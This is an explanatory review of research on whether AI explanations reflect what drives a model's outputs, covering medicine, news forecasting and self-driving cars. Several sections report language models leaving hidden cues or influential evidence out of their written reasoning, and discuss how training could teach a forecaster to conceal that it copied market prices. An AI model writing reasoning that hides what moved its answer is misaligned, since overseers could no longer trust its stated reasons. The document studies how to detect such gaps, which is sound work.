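Babic and colleagues doubt that explanations that approximate a model help users understand it. A common method fits a simple function to a black box's outputs and presents that function as the explanation, which may not match how the model produced them. Users then gain "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the model better. Changing a few pixels of an image can also produce a very different explanation, and an explanation may lead someone investigating a mistake to look for its cause in the wrong place. These objections apply less to a direct test, such as removing a news article and running the model again, because the result is the model's own output.

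In a 2021 article, Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam called current approaches to explainable AI in healthcare a "false hope". According to Cinà and colleagues, the three accept that explanations can be useful for studying a model in general, but not for making decisions about individual patients. A user often cannot tell whether an explanation makes sense in a particular case, and falls back on intuition.

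Cinà and colleagues reply that this applies mainly to images. If a heatmap highlights an area that looks like a kidney, the viewer doesn't know whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else there. A glucose reading has a clear meaning, and a doctor can judge whether it should matter. By this reasoning, explanations of individual forecasts should be more useful for Delphi-2M, whose inputs are mostly dated diagnoses, than for a driving model that works from camera images.

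In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians recognise a bad model. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to judge the causes of acute respiratory failure from case descriptions that included chest X-rays. Each clinician was to judge two cases unaided and six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the areas of the X-ray the model had used.

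*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps pointed to irrelevant signs such as low bone density. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes another biased model, which linked excess weight to heart failure and produced heatmaps that highlighted body fat.

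The clinicians' accuracy without a model was 73.0%.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model and heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model and heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm, but "no clear benefit" would be a safer summary, because the interval includes both a slight further loss and a recovery of more than half the damage. The result is still discouraging, because the heatmaps showed clinicians that the model was using bone or fat to diagnose pneumonia or heart failure, and most of the damage remained.

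Even a fully transparent model may not help people notice errors. In her talk, Ghassemi cited an experiment in which people were less likely to catch the same obvious mistakes when the model showed its formula than when it was a black box. Heatmaps don't seem to add much to good predictions either. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

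### Explanations written by language models

A written explanation is easier to read than a heatmap, but it may also be more persuasive. Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) found in *Deciphering Diagnoses*, an early study with three doctors, that explanations from language models made the doctors agree more often with the diagnoses they were given. Agreement helps only when the diagnosis is right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has a related limitation. Its participants saw only correct advice, so those who simply deferred to the model can't be distinguished from those who had learned to judge it well.

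In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people each judge 20 cases with the help of GPT-4o. Half predicted whether students would pass a course, and the other half whether people in census data earned more than a certain amount. Participants saw a prediction, which was sometimes wrong, either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

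The explanations did not significantly change accuracy, but neutral ones significantly increased how often people followed the model. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. The share of participants who did better than the model was 30% with predictions alone, 31% with neutral explanations and 23% to 24% with the two persuasive kinds, though these differences were not significant.

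This is compatible with the gains Mayne and colleagues found on similar census questions, because their observers had to predict the model's answer, not judge whether it was right.

Physicians can also fall into false reliance on large language models. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect alongside improved accuracy.

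In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was correct in 75% of cases. Some participants saw only its overall advice, while others also saw separate advice for each type of input, with explanations. Those who saw the fuller display followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice in 66.9% of cases, compared with 61.8% for the others. They did better because they followed the AI more often, not because they were better at telling good advice from bad.

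In every 100 cases, the fuller display led people to follow correct advice about 7.2 more times and wrong advice about 2.1 more times. It is harmful overall if following wrong advice does more than about 3.4 times as much damage as rejecting correct advice.

The best result for written explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). In the first experiment, 27 people tried to infer the missing panel in visual puzzles. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% once they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

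Two larger experiments compared types of support, one using visual puzzles and the other using logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. Each group had 20 people, and the AI was right on 60% of the questions.

| Experiment | Support | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice overridden or corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Overall advice only | 67.8% | 43.8% |
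| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Advice by input type and explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% |
| Cohen and colleagues, puzzles | Language-model explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Cohen and colleagues, puzzles | Probability of each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Cohen and colleagues, LSAT | Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Cohen and colleagues, LSAT | Language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Cohen and colleagues, LSAT | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
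| Cohen and colleagues, LSAT | Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the LSAT questions, the language model's explanations helped people use its correct answers and correct its wrong ones. People who saw the explanations had an overall accuracy of 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the answer and 60% for the AI alone. Even so, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. On the puzzles, the differences between types of support were not significant.

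The contrast is likely due in part to the fact that an LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument about it, so a reader can follow the explanation step by step and find any step that fails. Some of the contrast may also come from differences in the quality of the explanations, because the experiments used ChatGPT-5 for the LSAT and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the puzzle explanations.

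Readers have fewer ways to check a forecast. If a model writes that a rate cut is likely because inflation is falling, an analyst can look up the inflation figures, but nobody can yet check whether the cut will happen. Explanations should help most when the error is in a fact the reader can look up. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes work by Kim and colleagues that fits this. In that work, explanations could increase reliance on language models, while links to sources could help users reject wrong answers. Both could also make users less willing to ask follow-up questions.

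### Could something cheaper do the job?

London, like Babic and colleagues, would rather regulators focus on testing. Babic and colleagues noted that, up to 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared most AI medical devices because they were substantially equivalent to existing ones, usually without requiring a clinical trial. They wanted more trials, at least for riskier devices, to test how well the devices work when their intended users operate them. Such trials would also measure the over-reliance found in the experiments above.

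Cinà and colleagues argue that developers don't have to choose between explaining a model and testing it, because they should test it thoroughly either way. They add that trials are slow and expensive, and that an explanation could show that a model is clinically implausible before any patients take part.

Another option is to tell users when the model is likely to be wrong, as Ghassemi recommends. The evidence is mixed. Marusich and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which information about a model's uncertainty led to better decisions than predictions alone. But in Cohen and colleagues' experiments, showing the probability of each answer did not significantly improve accuracy on either task.

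On the puzzles, a fixed rule would have been more accurate than letting people see the AI's probabilities and decide for themselves. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5%, rather than 60.5%, if the AI's answer had counted whenever its top probability was far enough ahead of the next, and the person's answer had counted otherwise. They worked this out afterwards from the same answers, so the rule needs a test on new data. Still, the result suggests that confidence scores may be more useful for choosing who should make the decision than for informing the person making it.

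Confidence scores are much less useful against a systematic error. If a model gives every patient over 80 a high probability of pneumonia, its confidence won't flag those patients for review. Testing the model separately by age would reveal the problem, but only if someone thought to do it.

Monitoring has a particular weakness in forecasting because it can't reveal errors until outcomes are known. A doctor can often confirm a diagnosis within days, but a loan may take years to default and a long-range disease forecast may take decades to check. If a lender refuses a loan, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

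None of these statistical safeguards lets an individual dispute a particular decision. The loan applicant's 12% chance of default, for example, depends on a missed payment. If the bank recorded that payment wrongly, an explanation showing that the missed payment raised the forecast would help the applicant find the mistake, but evidence that the model is well calibrated would not. A right to inspect the record might also be enough if the applicant knew which entry to check.

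The critics' own proposals allow for some explanations. Babic and colleagues suggest letting users enter different inputs and see how a model's output changes, as doctors and parents might when using a decision aid for an extremely premature baby. That is an explanation based on inputs, though they offer it as an alternative to explainable AI. They also make an exception for decisions about scarce resources. If a model's predictions of kidney damage determine who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines, they prefer a model that people can read from the start, even if it is somewhat less accurate. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would extend that preference to high-stakes decisions generally.

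### What different recipients need

A person affected by a forecast most needs to be able to contest it. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025) gives the example of an applicant refused credit, for whom an explanation protects the right to challenge the decision. The applicant needs to know which facts counted against them and whether those facts were correct, but not how the model works in general. Medical and lending law already make it a duty to meet some of these needs. Patients may want something different, and *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (Ploug and Holm, 2025) argues that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate their interests.

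The limits of a good track record matter most to doctors and loan officers, who need to know whether to trust the next forecast. Experiments also support explanations least for this purpose, because explanations often increase reliance on both good and bad advice. Cinà and colleagues point out that doctors already weigh conflicting test results and could treat an explanation as further evidence. That would work best when doctors have time to compare the explanation with independent evidence. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, however, the biased model misled clinicians even though they could compare its explanations with symptoms, laboratory results and X-rays.

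A regulator's main concern is whether less burdensome safeguards are enough. Regulators can require trials, results for separate groups and limits on how a model may be used without asking for an explanation of any single forecast. They may still want to know what a model generally relies on. Ye and colleagues mention electricity companies that use demand forecasts to set prices and have to show regulators and consumers that the forecasts depend on reasonable factors. The explanation would have to be faithful, since a company could easily supply one that was merely plausible.

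Explanations are most useful to developers, who can repair the model. Developers can also test an explanation by changing the input or retraining the model. Ghassemi supports using explanations to audit models for flaws and biases, and Babic and colleagues accept that even imperfect approximations can help researchers improve a system. A patient or borrower usually cannot run such tests and depends on someone else to have checked the explanation.

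## Predicting news events: does the written reasoning show what moved the forecast?

Explanations of news forecasts are easier to check than most others, because the evidence is a handful of articles that anyone can remove or replace. Language models now forecast whether a central bank will cut rates or where a court will hold a hearing, and usually write out their reasoning before they answer.

Large-model forecasters predict news events about as well as very good human forecasters. Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) that ten professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots in the summer 2026 season of Metaculus's forecasting tournament. That difference could easily be due to chance, and a year earlier the gap was about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In August, de Neufville reported in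 *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus competition, though he works with a company that makes such agents.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, but the human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputes the comparison for that reason, and because the superforecasters worked largely alone rather than in teams. Good Judgment supplies human forecasts to clients, so it has an interest in the result.

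### Removing one article at a time

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of a news forecaster's reasoning. The researchers work for two companies with a commercial interest in the results. Eternis built the forecaster, and Goodfire specialises in reading models' internals, a method the study recommends. Goodfire's AI agent platform ran the experiments, with feedback and review from the researchers. Not all the results favour the companies, though, since they show that Eternis's model is overconfident.

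The main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, is the open model Qwen3-8B trained further on forecasting questions. It receives a question, some background and usually five article summaries. It then writes its reasoning, a short answer such as the name of a court, and the probability that this answer is correct. On the test questions, its answers were right about 37% of the time, and it gave them an average probability of about 50%.

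Sarfati and colleagues removed articles much as in the rate-cut example, but from the prompts for 354 real questions. They ran the model three times on each original prompt and three times on each version with one article missing. They measured the shift in the forecast as the difference between the two average probabilities.

They also measured how much the reasoning changed, using a similarity score based on shared words and character sequences. They compared the change with the normal variation between runs, since the model writes something different each time. For example, if the three original texts have an average similarity of 0.60 to one another, and the texts written without the article have a similarity of 0.52 to the originals, the reasoning has changed by 0.08. If the second figure were 0.61, the reasoning would count as unchanged.

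Across 1,303 pairs, each comparing an original prompt with the same prompt with an article removed, the shift in the forecast correlated only weakly with the change in the reasoning (0.215). Removing the article moved the probability by more than 0.05 in 460 pairs, but in 107 of those (23%) the reasoning didn't change. A reader comparing the written reasoning would have had little idea which articles affected the forecast most.

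Chance could explain part of the 23%. If the stated probability varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, two averages of three runs would differ by more than 0.05 about 22% of the time, even if the missing article had no effect. Sarfati and colleagues found shifts of that size in 35% of pairs. The reasoning would also count as unchanged about half the time for an article with no effect, because its score would be as likely to fall below zero as above it. More runs per prompt would help to show how many of the 107 pairs, if any, reflect random variation.

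The measurements have other weaknesses. Deleting one decisive sentence from a long text hardly changes its overall similarity to the original, while rewording the same argument can change it a lot. The probability refers to whichever answer the model gives, so if removing an article makes the model name a different court with the same confidence, the measured shift is zero even though the forecast has changed.

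### Planting a false article

In a second experiment, Sarfati and colleagues added an article instead of removing one. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a misleading article for each of 489 questions, and a Claude model then judged whether the forecaster's reasoning cited it.

| Did the false article move the forecast? | Did the reasoning mention it? | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 81.2% |
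| Yes | No | 2.5% |
| No | Yes | 14.7% |
| No | No | 1.6% |

False articles easily misled the forecaster, but it usually cited them in its written reasoning. That could help a reader, who can look up a cited article and find that it is false, but the forecast would still be wrong if nobody checked.

The reasoning did not mention the false article in 2.9% of the questions where that article moved the forecast. Sarfati and colleagues warn against comparing this rate directly with the 23% from the removal experiment, because the 23% is a share of article removals that moved the probability by more than 0.05, while the 2.9% is a share of questions where the model adopted the planted claim. The lower rate therefore doesn't establish that the model mentions false evidence more reliably than real evidence.

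The two experiments also use different standards of openness. In the first, the reasoning has to change when an article is removed. In the second, it passes if it cites the false article in any of three runs, even if it doesn't say how much the article mattered. A model that cited all five articles every time would do well on the second standard, but its citations wouldn't show which article moved the forecast. To compare the rates fairly, researchers would need to apply the same standard to both experiments, for example by checking whether the reasoning in the first experiment cited each influential article before they removed it.

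Real and planted articles also differ in content. Removing a real article can leave the reasoning much the same because the other four often report the same information, while a planted article introduces a new claim that the model has to accept or reject.

### Reading confidence from the model's internals

Sarfati and colleagues also trained probes to estimate whether the forecaster's answer was correct. As the forecaster reads the articles and writes its reasoning, each layer produces a list of activations for every token. A probe condenses the lists from one layer into a summary, φ, multiplies it by learned weights W and adds a constant b. It then turns the result into a probability:

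z = W · φ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The training examples were earlier forecasts, each labeled right or wrong. Training changes only the probe, not the forecaster. If the probe outputs p, the penalty is −log p for a correct answer and −log(1 − p) for a wrong one. Confident mistakes therefore get larger penalties. When the answer is wrong, an output of 0.9 gives a penalty of 2.30, and an output of 0.6 gives 0.92.

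Sarfati and colleagues tried all 36 layers and three ways of condensing the activations. They chose layer 21 and covariance pooling, which records how activations vary together across the text. The other two methods were a plain average over the tokens and attention pooling, which gives some tokens more weight.

To measure calibration, they grouped forecasts by their stated probability and compared each group's average probability with the share that came true. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

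ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of forecasts in group b and N is the total. In a hypothetical set of 100 forecasts, the model gives 60 a probability of 0.40, and 24 of those (40%) are right, so their gap is zero. It gives the other 40 a probability of 0.93, but 28 (70%) are right, so their gap is 0.23. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.23 = 0.092.

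The forecaster's error was 0.093, and the probe's was 0.044. When the forecaster stated a probability of about 0.93, it was right 70% of the time, and at about 0.75 it was right only 44% of the time. Sarfati and colleagues also tested the forecaster on questions from other news sources and trained similar probes for two general-purpose models from the GLM family.

| Forecaster and questions | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, probe |
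|---|---|---|
| Eternis 8B, main test | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| Eternis 8B, Sky Sports | 0.089 | 0.064 |
| Eternis 8B, Al Jazeera | 0.178 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 |

The probe did better in every comparison, although its error on the Al Jazeera questions was about three times as large as on the main test.

On the main test, the Eternis probe was no better than the model's stated confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, both assigned the higher probability to the right answer about 76% of the time. The probe's advantage was that its probabilities were closer to how often the answers were actually right. A simple table that converted a stated 0.93 into 0.70 might provide much of the same benefit without access to the model's internals. Sarfati and colleagues adjusted stated confidence in a similar way in a separate experiment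 with maths problems. For a model with calibration training, the adjusted confidence had a slightly lower error than the probe, 0.125 against 0.143. The case for probes is stronger for GLM-4.5-Air, where the probe was also better at picking out the right answers.

### Does the probe notice what the text leaves out?

For this question, Sarfati and colleagues used a different probe, with attention pooling at layer 20. In 1,792 cases, they compared its output before and after removing or planting an article. The size of the shift in the probe's output correlated at 0.565 with the size of the shift in the forecast, and the two shifted in the same direction in 84% of cases. In the 107 cases where the forecast moved but the reasoning stayed the same, the directions matched 78.5% of the time.

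Sarfati and colleagues therefore describe the probe as a lie detector, which seems too strong. The probe and the forecaster's stated probability both estimate the chance that the answer is correct, so it isn't surprising that they move together more closely than the stated probability and a measure of text similarity do. An omission in the reasoning also doesn't show that the model is hiding anything.

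The probe's shift was smaller when the reasoning stayed the same, averaging 0.065, than in other cases with similar shifts in the forecast, where it averaged 0.088. Sarfati and colleagues take this to mean that the model processes the two kinds of case differently. But the same difference could appear if random variation in the stated probability accounted for more of the cases with unchanged reasoning.

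A probe also doesn't identify the evidence behind a forecast. In these experiments, the researchers knew which article mattered because they had removed it. They could see its effect by comparing the probabilities the model stated with and without it, and the probe gave them a second measure of that effect. On a single forecast, a probe might show an analyst that 0.75 is too high, but not that the model relied too heavily on an article about bond yields.

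The probe may partly be detecting how hard the question is. Probes applied to the prompt alone, before the model had written anything, were about as good at predicting whether the answer would be right. Even if a probe can find information in the activations, the model may not use it. To show that it does, researchers would have to change those activations and see whether the forecast changed.

### Skipping the reasoning

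If the written reasoning produces the forecast, removing it should often change the answer. Sarfati and colleagues tested this with the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B. They put an empty reasoning section after the prompt, so that the model had to answer at once, and compared these answers with the ones it gave after normal reasoning.

The model's immediate answer matched its most common reasoned answer on 67% of the main test questions, and on 64% and 56% of two sets of Al Jazeera questions. Reasoning hardly changed the model's stated confidence. It improved accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on the main test and by less on the Al Jazeera sets.

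A 67% match is closer than it may seem, because the answers vary from run to run anyway. When the smaller 8B model reasoned normally, its most common answer to a question came up in at most 66% of runs. Some of the 32B model's mismatches are therefore probably ordinary variation rather than changes caused by reasoning.

Sarfati and colleagues also compared the probabilities the 32B model gave to different answers before and after it reasoned. On about two-thirds of questions, reasoning raised the probability of the leading answer. When the model's immediate answer was wrong, it corrected the answer after reasoning only 4% of the time and settled on the same wrong answer 72% of the time. In most of these cases, the right answer wasn't among the candidates the model started with.

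If the immediate answers cluster around one candidate, the model can skip the reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues found that a rule of this kind cut the generated text by 30% to 47% with no measurable loss of accuracy. Most forecasts therefore don't need the written argument that comes with them. The argument could still accurately describe what the model took from the articles. The experiment also doesn't rule out that the text influences the forecast when the model does write it, because a model can reach the same answer with or without written reasoning.

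### Inference, memory and answers already in the news

A model may make a correct forecast mostly by finding the answer in an article. Eternis-Forecaster 8B was right 86% to 94% of the time when one of the articles contained the answer, and 26% to 33% of the time when none did.

If the model is right about 90% of the time when the articles contain the answer and about 30% of the time when they don't, an overall accuracy of 37% implies that the articles contained the answer for about one question in eight. Those questions would account for more than a quarter of the model's correct answers. They may also be easier in other ways, since journalists tend to name the likely winner or the obvious venue.

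Sarfati and colleagues consider the model's use of the articles desirable, which is reasonable if an article published before the event announces the venue. If the article appeared after the event, the model took the result from it. In either case, the model's accuracy on such questions is weak evidence of how accurate it will be when nobody has published the answer.

A model can also answer from memory instead of by inference. One test question was where Rangers and Club Brugge would play the second leg of a football tie in August 2025. The search found no relevant articles, but anyone who knew which club was at home and the name of its stadium could answer. A model trained on later news might even repeat the venue from reports of the match in its training data.

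In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) avoided the second problem with Prophet Arena, a benchmark that collects questions from the prediction market Kalshi before anyone knows the outcomes. They also tested memory by asking models about 100 events from before their training data ended. In economics and politics, GPT-5 was right about every event it claimed to remember. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed to recognise events in every category, but almost all their memories of weather and political events were wrong. A model's claim to remember an event therefore needs checking, like any other reason it states.

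A forecaster can also take its answer from other forecasters. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. A skilled independent forecaster would often agree with the market too, but rarely so closely. In Prophet Arena, models that saw only market prices did almost as well on average as models that also saw the news. Market prices pose the same problem as the bond yields in the rate-cut example.

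Sometimes the written reasoning shows that a forecast relied on market prices. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system matched the market's record on US interest-rate decisions. The system's rationale for one meeting included a statement that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. It is harder to tell from the text how much the market price contributed. Before a match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal, the market gave Madrid about a 74% chance of winning. GPT-4o gave 70%, citing Madrid's problems with its line-up and its new coach. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 79%, putting more weight on an injury to Al Hilal's top scorer. Both mentioned the market, but each may have started from 74% and adjusted slightly or worked mainly from the news, and the explanation could be sensible in either case.

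An explanation of a news forecast should therefore show where the answer came from, and researchers can check most of the possible sources by changing the prompt.

| Where the answer came from | What the explanation should report | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Inference from several articles | Which articles mattered, and how much | Remove them one at a time and in groups |
| An article that contains the answer | The article and its date | Remove it, and check whether it appeared before the event |
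| Memory | That the answer doesn't depend on the articles | Remove all the articles, and compare events before and after the end of training |
| A market price | The price and any adjustment to it | Hide or change the price |

The checks can overlap. For example, an answer that stays the same when every article is removed might come from memory or from a sound guess based on general knowledge. Questions about events after training ended help to separate the two.

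### Omissions in other kinds of reasoning

Researchers found gaps in language models' stated reasoning well before they tested news forecasters. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues in which language models often used hidden cues to reach an answer but left them out of their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that newer reasoning models also seldom mentioned hints that had clearly influenced them.

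This seems at odds with the planted articles, which the Eternis model nearly always cited. The reason may be that forecasts normally cite news articles but not hints about the right answer. If so, written reasoning will be least reliable about influences that don't look like legitimate evidence, which are the ones an auditor most wants to find.

Training could make such omissions more common. If a developer penalised a forecasting model for writing that it had copied a market price, the model might learn to cite the news instead while its forecasts still followed the price. Hiding the price during training, or penalising forecasts that follow it too closely, would be safer.

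### Grading the reasoning

In Prophet Arena, Yang and colleagues asked models to set out their reasoning in a structured form and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade its quality from 1 to 5 on five aspects: the choice of sources, the evidence taken from them, how well the model combined that evidence, whether the final probabilities followed from the argument, and how well the model recognised uncertainty.

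To check Claude's grades, people scored 170 of the same texts without seeing those grades or which model had written each text. Their scores differed from Claude's by 0.42 points on average, and more than 94% were within one point. That is good agreement, but most models had average grades between 3 and 4, so the scores would often have been within a point of each other by chance.

The models differed most in how well they combined evidence, with GPT-5 scoring 4.14, Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.19 and Llama 4 Scout 2.29. Yang and colleagues conclude that this skill accounts for much of the difference in forecasting performance, but their results only partly support this. Llama 4 Scout, which scored lowest, also had the largest forecasting error on a set of 100 events. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost identical average squared errors (0.165 and 0.166), even though their scores differed by nearly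 a full point.

Grading can help developers find where a model misreads an article, ignores an obvious counterargument or gives a probability that doesn't fit its own argument. But the grader sees only one version of the prompt, so it can't tell whether the evidence in a well-argued text moved the forecast. The grades measure what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. Even the score for whether the probabilities follow from the argument measures only whether the text and the numbers agree.

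Graders can also be inconsistent. Tapwal and colleagues asked language models to compare pairs of summaries and explain their choices. Changing labels unrelated to the summaries' quality affected both the choices and the explanations. A longer or more confident style also swayed the models when the summaries were identical. These experiments didn't involve forecasts, but a grader with the same bias might reward a forecaster for sounding confident.

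Tapwal and colleagues reduced the effect by making the judge write down its evidence, with quotations, before it scored anything, and then preventing it from changing those notes. A similar procedure would make Prophet Arena's grades more consistent but still wouldn't test faithfulness.

Asking a forecaster for better-organised reasoning also had little effect on its predictions. Yang and colleagues tested 12 model versions with and without the structured prompt and found no significant difference in forecasting error for any of them. They suggest that the structured text serves mainly as a summary. This fits the Eternis results, in which most answers were in place before the reasoning began. A developer could therefore make a forecaster's explanations much easier to read without changing how it makes its forecasts.

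## Driving: does the car follow the reasons it states?

After a self-driving car hits someone, crash investigators want to know why it moved as it did, regulators want to know whether other cars will do the same, and engineers need to know what to change. The car's written reasons could answer these questions, but only if its movement depended on them. Researchers can test this more directly for driving than for news, because they can edit the text and measure in metres how far the planned path shifts.

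On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then pulled forward about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator, attributes the second movement to the car's Collision Detection Subsystem, which classified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull over instead of staying where it was. Cruise recalled 950 units to update the subsystem.

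Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, reached the same conclusion about the side-impact label. In its summary of Exponent's findings, Cruise also mentions a mapping error that kept the software from recognising that the car was already in the outermost lane. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses the redacted version of Exponent's analysis to reconstruct the crash and finds weaknesses well beyond one component.

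| Seconds from impact | What the car's software did |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | Predicted that the pedestrian would cross its lane, and kept accelerating |
| −4.8 | Predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that could meet, but did not consider a collision between them |
| −2.0 | Lost continuous track of the pedestrian, after the Nissan had hit her |
| −0.78 | Did not brake as she entered its lane, although braking then would have avoided contact |
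| −0.25 | Sent commands to steer and brake |
| 0 | Hit her at 18.6 mph and registered a side impact |
| 1.83 | Began to pull over, a twentieth of a second after stopping |

In its summary, Cruise says the car "unavoidably" struck her, which is hard to reconcile with the fourth row. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. Koopman takes this to mean that investigators also have to look for situations the design can't handle, even when every part works as built.

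Investigators can draw up such a table because a modular system passes predictions, tracks and labels from one part to the next. An end-to-end model has no part that outputs "side impact". Investigators would have the camera images, the car's speed, the path and, for a driving VLA, a short text. If they also had the weights, the exact inputs and the random noise from which the model generated the path, they could rerun the moment with the pedestrian removed from the images or with different text. Reading the text would be the quickest way to learn why the model chose that path, but only if the text had influenced it.

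### What companies have to record and report

In the US, Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) under the agency's Standing General Order, and did so the next day. NHTSA then asked the company about incidents in which its system did not "continuously detect and correctly classify" a road user and did not respond appropriately. Those terms suit a modular system because it records how it classified each object, which an end-to-end model may not do.

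The recall form has a separate field for the cause of a defect. Cruise entered "NR" ("not reported") there, although it attributed the defect to the side-impact label in its description.

A company can also have the data without explaining it. An investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024), found that the company had planned to let its video of the crash "speak for itself" in meetings with officials. Nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging in its first meetings with regulators, and in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly.

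On 24 June 2026, a UN vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that the car drives at least as well as a competent human, monitor and report its performance on the road, and fit a system that records safety-relevant data. The UK and the US supported the regulation.

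In March, the drafting group's Japanese co-chair said the draft rules relied more on the manufacturer's safety case, the documented argument that its system is safe, than on pass/fail criteria, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. A proposed amendment would have required camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. In the Cruise crash, that window, if centred on the impact, would have missed the pedestrian stepping into the crosswalk and the last 1.8 seconds before the car came to rest. But *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the car-part suppliers' group CLEPA, warns that mandatory storage of non-essential data could needlessly raise costs.

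The duties described in these summaries concern what happened and whether the system is safe enough. None requires a record of why the model chose a path. A manufacturer might still use a VLA's written reasons in its safety case, but it would then need evidence that the car follows them.

### Why the text may not be the cause

A driving VLA usually writes its text before it produces a path, but coming first doesn't make the text a cause. The model writes a text, c, based on the scene, x, which includes the camera images and the car's recent motion. It then draws a path, a, from the distribution

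p(a | c, x)

This second step also takes the scene, x, as input. If the model has learned to get everything it needs from x, the distribution is the same whatever the text, c, contains, and the text doesn't affect the decision.

How easily this can happen depends on the design. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) describes several designs. AutoVLA writes its reasons and its path as tokens in one sequence, so every word is part of the context for the path. Alpamayo's separate action part draws on the language part's internal states. ORION passes its planner a single planning vector instead of the text. In OmniDrive, the planning part doesn't use the written reasoning, so the text cannot have affected the path.

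*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 171 papers on reasoning in driving. It calls after-the-fact rationalisation the core risk of models that describe the scene in words. Their text may look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the action.

Manalu and colleagues also discuss earlier work by Song and colleagues, who trained driving models with and without written reasoning and found that planning could remain strong without it. This suggests that models don't need the text to plan well, but it doesn't show whether a trained model uses the text it writes.

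### Editing the reasons

To find out, Manalu and colleagues, who work at the Korean university KAIST, kept each scene fixed and changed only the model's text. They tested AutoVLA, ORION and two versions of Alpamayo, R1 and 1.5. They used five kinds of edit:

- deleting the text
- replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length
- inserting a decision from another scene
- negating the decision with a fixed template, so that "stop to yield to the pedestrian" became an instruction to proceed
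- having a language model rewrite the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right"

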